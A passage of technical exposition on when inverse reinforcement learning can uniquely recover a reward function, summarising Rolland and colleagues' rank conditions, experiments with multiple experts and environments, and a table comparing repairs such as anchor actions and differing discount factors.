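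If the experts differ only in their discount factors, the condition reduces to the completeness condition. Adding an expert with a second discount factor therefore makes an action-dependent reward recoverable in exactly those environments where one expert is enough to recover a state-only reward. It does not help in the three-state process, because that process is not complete.

A second environment is not always enough either. Suppose that in a second version of the three-state process, the risky action always leads to z, while the safe action still leads to y. In both versions, the risky action leads only to x or z, so raising the value function by 1 in those two states changes the implied reward by the same amounts in each version. Observing both experts therefore cannot rule out that change.

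Rolland and colleagues found that the condition held in all 100 random problems they tested, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held in a 100-cell grid where the agent did not always move as intended. Two experts with different amounts of this noise, or with different discount factors, were enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

They also prove that no number of experts is enough if part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions and the other variables, like a share price that a small investor cannot move. This holds even if that part evolves differently for each expert.

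The learned reward can still be useful in such cases. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for testing whether every reward that fits the observed experts leads to the optimal policy in a given new environment. It holds when observing another expert in that environment would not narrow the set of possible rewards. In a grid with random wind, the reward recovered from four experts who faced different wind patterns differed from the true one, but an agent trained on it was still optimal for an unseen pattern.

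Rolland and colleagues' other example is a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, recovering the reward requires a rank of 799, but two experts gave only 552. The reward still transferred to a firm whose productivity was far more volatile. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the two experts determined it exactly, with no free constant.

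In practice the analyst has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can change a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore suggest checking how far the estimated matrix is from losing rank. With four actions and discount factors of at most 0.9, its second-smallest singular value should exceed about 2.5 times the error in the estimated transition matrices. If there is too little data to meet this threshold, the matrix can pass the rank test because of estimation error.

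### What each repair asks of the user

| Repair | Can the score equal A*? | Is the reward unique up to a constant? | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged next state, action-dependent reward | Yes | No | Access to the environment and a transition model |
| Averaged next state, state-only reward | Yes, if the true reward is state-only and the model is accurate | Only if the transition law is complete | The same, and good reason to believe the reward is state-only |
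| Anchor action | Yes | Yes, in states the expert visits | The true reward of one action in every state |
| Two discount factors | Yes | Only if the transition law is complete | Two experts with the same reward, and both discount factors |
| Two environments | Yes | Only if the rank condition holds | Two experts with the same reward, and both transition laws |

The last three repairs start from the expert's action probabilities and do not need AIRL's discriminator. All five repairs also need the discount factors and the weight that the experts place on entropy.

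An anchor is practical when one option has a known price, as in the bus problem, but a robot has no obvious action whose reward the designer knows in every state. Observing experts in two environments may be easier, and Rolland and colleagues suggest that one expert who adapts to changing conditions could serve as both.

The repairs also differ in whether the data can reveal a false assumption. Anchor rewards supply one number per state, which is exactly what the policy leaves undetermined, so the equations always have a solution and a wrong anchor goes unnoticed. With two experts there are nk equations with a rank of at most 2n − 1, so some equations are left over to check the assumption that the experts share a reward. If they don't, the equations will usually have no solution, and the analyst will know that something is wrong.
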